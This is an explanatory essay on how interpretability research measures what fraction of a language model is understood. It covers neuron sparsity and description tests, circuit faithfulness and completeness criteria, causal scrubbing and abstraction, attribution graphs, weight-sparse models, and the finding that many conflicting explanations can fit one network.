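In the first test, which concerned sparsity, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, which would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every neuron's small contribution had mattered, the loss would have jumped, and describing only strong activations would have been pointless. But deleting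 the weakest activations is a small change, because they are already close to zero. The neurons that are kept also differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92 percent of the neurons are unused. A small average increase in loss can also hide large increases on a few rare tokens.

A sparsity figure also needs a point of comparison. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features and showed that the two are equally sparse bases for describing a model's computation.

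The second test measured how many distinct roles each neuron plays. For a given neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output in many different contexts, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed that of the rest. Many modes of similar weight would have refuted the claim. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Because a clustering method can be biased toward finding few clusters, the study includes baselines with random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. This is the right control because, if these mixtures also had equally few modes, the result would come from the method. The random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*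 serve the same purpose.

For the third group of tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model that saw only the description then had to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time. A description of the wrong topic would have failed this test, but one that is too broad could pass because random text is easy to reject. For example, "mentions of American places" would do very well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, though passages about Utah or Wyoming would show that the description is too broad. Accuracy on such a test can also make a description of a rare event look better than it is. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time whether it fires or not. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real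 cases and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The simulation test is harder to pass. The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description, and the researchers put these predictions into the model in place of the real activations. They report how much of the damage from removing the neuron this repaired, as a share of the most that could be repaired:

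$$R = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}.$$

Each $L$ is the model's loss under one condition. The result was 73 percent. A vague description would have repaired little of the damage. Unlike a plain correlation, this score gives most weight to the tokens on which the neuron matters to the model. Measuring the repair against the best possible repair, rather than the total damage, makes the score more lenient. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair undoes 0.008 of that, a score of 73 percent means undoing 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total damage. The test also covered only strong activations.

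Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Wrong descriptions would probably not have produced such text. The result shows that the described content is enough to activate a neuron, but other content might activate it too. For example, a description that mentioned only Colorado could pass this test for the Colorado neuron, even though that neuron also responds to tornadoes.

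Most of these results concern strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile on the positive side or below the 3rd on the negative side. The descriptions also predict these activations best. This supports a claim about what neurons in this one model do when they have the most influence.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that Goodfire had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left untouched a "shared" expert that processes every token. Adding its roughly 500 neurons to both numbers raises the share kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, about 12 percent of them must be kept to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, which is still sparse.

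inneratom-ai then applied the same limit to 23 open models. In Gemma 3 the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, though only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. So larger models are sparser by one measure, while anyone who wants to explain a single prediction has more neurons to read.

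In the same tests, neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to their experts. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

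### Counting parts and weighing them

Every figure so far gives each neuron or pole one vote. Suppose that a network has 100 parts, and that 90 of them have good short descriptions. Removing any one of the 90 raises the loss by 0.01, and removing any one of the other 10 raises it by 0.09. The two groups then have the same total effect:

$$90 \times 0.01 = 0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.09 = 0.9.$$

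The same network and descriptions can give three different figures for how much of the network is understandable. Counting parts gives 90 percent, and weighting them by effect gives 50 percent. If the descriptions capture only 73 percent of what their parts do, coverage by effect falls to $0.73 \times 0.5$, or about 37 percent.

Nobody has shown that the unexplained 2 to 4 percent of poles in Qwen3-32B account for a disproportionate share of the effect. Strong activations are both the most influential and the easiest to describe, which is mildly reassuring, but this finding compares activations within the same neuron. The neurons that couldn't be described may still be more important than the others. Researchers could test this by removing all the unexplained poles at once, separately removing an equal number of explained poles with similar activation strengths, and comparing the damage.

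Weighing a network's parts by the effect of removing them is difficult because these effects do not simply add up. Adding the effects of removing each of the six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B separately would give the group almost no weight, although removing all six together has a large effect.

### Converting lost accuracy into training compute

One way to avoid adding up parts is to replace a whole layer with what the researchers' tool has captured of it, and see how well the network still works. Researchers do this with sparse autoencoders. They put the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations and let the rest of the network run on it. The usual score, "loss recovered", compares the result with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

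$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

This score is usually high because a network performs terribly with a whole layer's activations zeroed, and almost any replacement does better. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a stricter measure, which is how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as badly as the rebuilt one. By that measure, inserting a single state-of-the-art autoencoder usually left a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the original compute. Studying circuits of such features requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which can reduce performance further.

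The conversion relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of models of many sizes. If $C$ is the training compute, spent in the best way, the loss roughly follows

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Solving for the compute that matches the rebuilt network gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{rebuilt}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - E}{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

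Suppose the original loss is 2.0, with $E = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, close to the published values for Chinchilla, the DeepMind model behind the best-known scaling law. Suppose also that the loss with zeroed activations is 11, about what a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of 60,000 tokens.

| Loss of the rebuilt network | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
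| 2.06 | 99 percent | 30 percent |
| 2.3 | 97 percent | 1 percent |
| 2.9 | 90 percent | 0.01 percent |

The gap is so wide because the last small improvements in loss take by far the most compute. Bushnaq similarly notes that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Much of the difference between a strong model and a weak one lies in the last few hundredths of loss, which an explanation can miss while still accounting for nearly all of the easy predictions.

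In a reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao largely agreed and said that comparison with zeroed activations "gives misleadingly big numbers". Gao also wanted a second axis for whether people can give explanations of a feature's activity that are both necessary and sufficient. The Goodfire descriptions only partly meet this strict standard. Text written from them activates the neurons, which shows a good deal of sufficiency, but a description that omits the tornadoes fails on necessity. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replied and accepted Bushnaq's point, but warned that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, which makes the conversion uncertain.

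Goodfire's own result shows how uncertain the compute measure is. On the assumptions behind the table, a 2.9 percent rise in loss is equivalent to losing about 70 percent of the training compute, which most people would consider a large effect. If the original loss is 3.0 instead of 2.0, the same rise is equivalent to losing about 35 percent. The result depends on the text, the tokenizer and a value of $E$ that nobody can observe directly. The compute measure is therefore useful for showing that a score is inflated, but much less useful for calculating a precise one.

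### How 90 percent and 0.01 percent can both be right

The last row of the table shows one network scoring 90 percent on one scale and 0.01 percent on another. Cammarata's and Hilton's figures also measure different things, though they were not derived in this way. Cammarata's is the percentage of neuron poles in an open model of moderate size whose strong activations have one main function. Hilton's is a percentage of the "inner workings" of the best models. The news report gives no unit for Hilton's figure, which is probably best read as a judgement of scale.

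Coverage could also be measured by interactions between neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons. A team that had described 90 percent of the neurons and worked out how the neurons in 10 million pairs affect each other would have covered only 0.01 percent of the pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter much, so counting all of them understates the team's progress, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter. In his reply to critics, Cammarata agreed that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question. A dictionary of neurons also doesn't explain any single behaviour from end to end.

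The other objections concern how much follows from the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, when Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis, but is less fair now that the companion study has appeared. Potts's other point stands, because that study tested neurons mostly one at a time. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that the news had limits and was not a full solution.

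For people who care about safety, the choice of text may matter more than the issues above. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of Goodfire's evidence but returns to the original purpose of interpretability, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had planned for. Researchers can understand a neuron's main job on ordinary text and still learn little about its role in a prompt unlike anything in the sample. The loss has the same limitation because it is an average over whatever text the researchers chose.

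Nanda was already sceptical when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explained that he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular problems and measuring progress by results. A claim about most neurons can also be tested on particular problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out single neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

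## Claims that an explanation is complete

Researchers explain how a network produces a particular behaviour by looking for a circuit, the set of components responsible for it. They then have to establish whether the circuit accounts for all of the behaviour or only part of it. Saying that 26 components produce a behaviour implies that the remaining components don't, so it is a claim about the whole network even though it concerns a single behaviour.

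### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The two scores differed by 3.56 on average, and a gap that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

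The circuit consists of attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence about other people, and noting which replacements shrank the gap. They identified 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to steer the name mover heads away from "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two other groups provide a second way to detect the repetition, and another makes the right answer less likely, possibly to guard against confident mistakes.

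The seventh group, the backup heads, was a surprise. When the researchers switched off all the name mover heads at once, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. Some of them do quite different things in the intact network, so nobody would have recognised them as backups without first switching off the name mover heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(\cdot)$ the average gap when only the listed components work normally. Wang and colleagues switched off the other components by fixing each at its average activation over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name appears twice but keeps more general information, such as that a name should come next.

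A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Here the difference was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, and the circuit therefore recovered 87 percent of the performance.

Faithfulness alone cannot reveal a missing duplicate. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either works. One of them is perfectly faithful but is only half the explanation. The completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to react alike to the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

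$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the whole of the first duplicate, the circuit has nothing left while the model still succeeds, and the omission shows.

Minimality guards against padding. For every component $v$ in the circuit there should be some $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that $v$ matters at least when certain other components are gone.

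Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested completeness on a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small mismatches. A greedy search for bad cases found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original gap. Every component passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, with an effect of 1 percent.

A simpler circuit that left out both the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer had a faithfulness error of 0.1, lower than the full circuit's 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation, but removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

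None of the three scores reflects the circuit's reliance on the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running normally throughout. When they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So it takes the 26 heads and all the MLP blocks together to recover 87 percent of the performance. Knowing the circuit did help the researchers predict a failure. Since the circuit relies on detecting repetition, a second mention of Mary should cause confusion. In such sentences the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra mention was of John. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

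### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria concern which components matter, so a circuit could satisfy them even if the researchers had misunderstood what each component computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes a way to test that understanding too. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small computation, match each step to a part of the network, and then swap activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that swapping makes no difference.

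For example, a network might receive three numbers and be meant to answer "true" if the first or the second exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and no other part affects the answer. One round of the test could go as follows.

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). Under the hypothesis, D is true.
2. Pick another input at random on which D is true, say (8, 0, 4). On this input A is true and B is false.
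3. Compute A from any input whose first number exceeds 3, say (4, 1, 9), and B from any input whose second number does not, say (2, 3, 5).
4. Take everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis from other random inputs.
5. Let D combine these activations, and compare the network's output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well on this patchwork as on ordinary inputs. A score of 0 percent means it performs as it does with shuffled labels, and 100 percent means it performs normally.

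Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. Two partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88 and 84 percent, and the full version recovered 72 percent. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs used in a single run. Redwood also tested a hypothesis about induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, if a text has already mentioned Aunt Sally, they predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". The simple account of these heads recovered 35 percent, and allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86 percent. Part of such a rise comes simply from ruling out swaps, which every added path does. A hypothesis that everything matters would permit no swaps, so it would score 100 percent without explaining anything.

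The method can also pass a wrong hypothesis. It cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the test data, and leaving out components that work against a behaviour can make an incomplete account look complete. One of the developers, Buck Shlegeris, later regretted assuming that it was clear what the scores meant. Shlegeris also concluded that researchers could not produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models, and that they should judge their techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks. A colleague replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several toy models, including one that does modular addition.

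### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis with swaps that should change the network's output in a predicted way, whereas the swaps in causal scrubbing should leave the output unchanged. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Researchers run it on 1 + 2 + 3 but copy in the activations that supposedly hold $S$ from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. Under the hypothesis, $S$ is now 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. If it still outputs 6, the network isn't using those activations as $S$.

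The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such pairs on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{x,\,x'}\left[\,M_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow S(x')}(x)\,\right].$$

Here $M$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $h$ the chosen activations, $x$ the input and $x'$ the input that supplies the replacement.

Researchers have to decide which activations to match with which step. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that they may miss a real structure if they guess wrong. Searching for the match automatically avoids this problem, but a search with enough freedom will always find some match, even if the structure isn't there.

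### Checking the intermediate steps

Both of these tests mainly check the network's answers, but a network can give the predicted answer for a reason other than the one in the explanation. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) add direct checks on the intermediate steps. They split the network into steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the explanation into matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after step $i$ into the terms of the explanation, and $\gamma_i$ translates back. Each condition below must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

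| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{1:i}(x)) = h_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | The explanation, run from the start, predicts the network's state after step $i$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{1:i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{1:i-1}(x)))$ | Given the network's actual state before step $i$, the explanation predicts the next one |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{i+1:n}(\gamma_i(h_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | Replacing the first $i$ steps by their explanation leaves the answer unchanged |
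| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{i+1:n}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{1:i-1}(x)))))$ | Replacing only step $i$ leaves the answer unchanged |

Checking each component separately is not enough to show that an explanation is complete, because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each fail on 5 percent of inputs could together fail on half of all inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and at most five variables can be true. By their account, the first layer sorts the symbols into clauses. In the second, 34 neurons each respond to formulas that particular assignments of true and false would satisfy, and the network answers yes if any of these neurons is strongly active. They described the neurons in two ways, with plain lists of assignments and with more detailed decision trees. Putting the plain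 lists in place of the neurons changed the answer for about 0.3 percent of formulas, and the decision trees changed it for 1.3 percent. But the plain lists were wrong about which neurons were active for 31 percent of formulas, against 18 percent for the trees. A test on answers alone would have favoured the worse description of what happens inside. (Even 18 percent is less bad than it looks, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure.)

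These error rates depend on what counts as a match. The explanation of the first layer had no errors on the test set if the order of the two terms in a clause is ignored, but it failed on about 85 percent of formulas if the order counts. The rates are also estimates from sampled inputs, and only a formal bound would cover every input. The study also examined a network for modular addition. Both networks are tiny, and each does one exactly defined task. For most behaviours of a large language model, researchers would first have to write the explanation as a program.

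### How far the scores depend on the method

The 87 percent score for the indirect-object circuit is one of many possible figures, depending on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that go into such a test and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. When they varied the test on this circuit, switching off individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With the token positions that the original study specified, the median then went well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit alone typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ignored the specified token positions.

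The score also depends on whether researchers average the gaps before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's gap is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3.0 and 0.4. Averaging the gaps first gives $3.4/4.1$, or 83 percent. Calculating the percentages first gives 75 and 400 percent, which average about 238 percent. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. An average can hide this because scores that are too high offset others that are too low.

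Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they don't claim that one method is right. Setting activations to zero destroys even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information. Replacing activations with averages preserves it, so the circuit doesn't have to produce it. They demonstrated this on a tiny network compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the tokens' positions. The connection is necessary if researchers set it to zero but unnecessary if they swap in its value from another input, because the positions are the same in both inputs. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover this network's true circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation in the search and in the definition of the true circuit,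 all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. For equivalence, the circuit should outscore the full model on 40 to 60 percent of prompts. For independence, the model's scores with the circuit removed should be unrelated to its original scores. For minimality, removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing a superfluous one, which the researchers measured by adding random connections to the circuit.

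| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into artificial networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (ending a war after the year it began) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

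Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect. This is compatible with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than connections and chose $K$ separately for each head to bring out its effect. Despite the failures, the circuits are not arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. Passes also deserve some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when there is no clear difference in the data. Passing is easier with little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

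Later researchers have varied the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether circuits that an automatic method found on one version of the indirect-object task also work on other versions. Each circuit had 5 percent of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on the two-person sentences themselves. The search method is therefore partly responsible for the low scores, along with any real difference in how the model handles the versions.

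### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took another approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They explained a model's output on one prompt at a time, using learned features instead of whole heads. To do this, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks from their inputs using a few active features, and a feature at one layer can contribute to all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best version, with 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so this figure leaves out the easiest cases.

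To study a particular prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder missed. If $m^{(i)}$ is the real output of the MLP block in layer $i$ and $\hat m^{(i)}$ the transcoder's version, then

$$m^{(i)} = \hat m^{(i)} + e^{(i)},$$

where the error term $e^{(i)}$ is a fixed list of numbers for this prompt that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each head takes from each position. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but that is no evidence for the explanation. A transcoder that always produced zeros would do so too, with the entire computation in the error terms.

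A more informative measure is the share of influence on the output that runs through features. In one example graph, this share was 0.61 on a strict score and 0.80 on one that gives partial credit. The full graph of influences can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and test the groups by changing them in the original model.

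For the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Across many pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate after many layers.

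The method fails on some prompts. In the Aunt Sally example, the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't explain the more interesting step, how the induction head picked out that word, because the method freezes the attention patterns. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

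Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as existence proofs, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the tools' release for use on open models, similarly says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

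Showing that a mechanism operates on one prompt is much weaker than explaining a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Arora and colleagues also studied. When Lindsey's team replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that, on this prompt, the answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state. The model could still have memorised the answer for other cities, and even here the researchers found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. In a study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half the poems. They cannot tell whether the model did not plan a rhyme in the other poems or the transcoder missed the plan.

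Combining many graphs is hard because the parts change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku continues with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The connections between features exist independently of any prompt, but many link features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. For addition, the researchers could avoid this problem by keeping only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and most of the remaining connections made sense. There is no such complete list of inputs for tasks like refusing a harmful request or writing a poem.

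### Training networks to have small circuits

If complete circuits in ordinary networks are too large to find or read, researchers can train networks to have smaller ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, leaving only a few dozen connections per neuron. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit from the model greatly reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This is strong evidence by the field's standards, but completeness in the sense of Wang and colleagues also requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the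 same parts of the circuit are removed from both.

A sparse model is less capable than a dense model of the same dimensions because most of its weights are zero. Comparing models with a similar loss is fair for measuring circuit size, but it means the dense models in the comparison were no better at predicting text than the sparse ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) says only that sparse models keep "some language modeling capability".

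That study examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation of their own, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. The study also counted the zeros as trivially interpretable, which can make a total look better than it is. If 99 percent of the weights are zero and half of the rest have explanations, 99.5 percent of all weights count as interpretable, even though half of the nonzero weights remain unexplained.

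Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between the two models at each layer, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. Researchers could then look for a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. As with the transcoder, the two models could compute matching activations in different ways.

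## Claims that an explanation is the only one

Papers on circuits often refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. Patching shows only that a group of parts is *a* mechanism by which the answer can change. Joshi and colleagues point out that before calling it *the* mechanism, a researcher must also rule out other groups that would have the same effect. Completeness tests find some of these groups, such as hidden duplicates, but they don't check whether a different account of what the parts compute would fit equally well.

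### What the evidence leaves open

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. A claim is identifiable if it has the same truth value under every hypothesis in the class. Suppose a network takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). It could compute this as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

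| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which of the two recipes the network uses, so both belong to the same equivalence class. The claim "the output is 0 when both inputs are 1" is identifiable from this evidence, but "the network first computes A or B" is not. Examining the network's activations should distinguish the recipes, because their intermediate columns differ, unless the activations fit both.

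### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that conflicting explanations usually fit the same network. They trained networks on XOR and other logical functions, keeping the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They fixed the behaviour and the type of explanation in advance, so that two different results would conflict rather than describe the same thing at different levels. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

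Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. The readings averaged about 536 per circuit and totaled 45,543. Then they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. A match had to pass every swap test, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. They tried only the two algorithms above, and both matched the network, in 159 ways altogether.

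These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues printed the full list of matches for another XOR network. In one explanation on that list, a neuron computes "A and B", and in another the same neuron computes "not (A and B)". Most people would call that one explanation with the labels reversed. But the list also places "A or B" in either of two neurons, which is a real disagreement, and the two recipes in the main example differ in substance.

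The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, which is mildly reassuring about large models that use their neurons for many things. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. These results don't prove that language models have the same problem, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects it to disappear with scale should show why.

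### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Because features often lie along directions rather than in single neurons, researchers usually allow more freedom when they match a network to an algorithm. They apply an invertible map $\phi$ to a layer's activations $h$, replace one part of the result with its value from another input, and map back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with one part replaced}\big).$$

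If $\phi$ is a rotation, the parts are directions in the space of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction (matching a network's states to an algorithm's under interventions) does not limit $\phi$ to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove from five premises that the match is trivial without some limit on $\phi$.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are, so they use up only a small part of the continuous space of activations.
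2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give one to each step of the algorithm and keep at least one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Therefore, for any algorithm that solves the same task, some $\phi$ makes the network match it perfectly. By the second premise, the activations determine the input, so $\phi$ can compute from them the value the algorithm would hold at a given step and write that value into one part. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can compute the algorithm's new answer and return activations that produce it. Such activations exist by the third premise. The map thus carries out the algorithm, using the network as a record of the input and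 a way of producing outputs.

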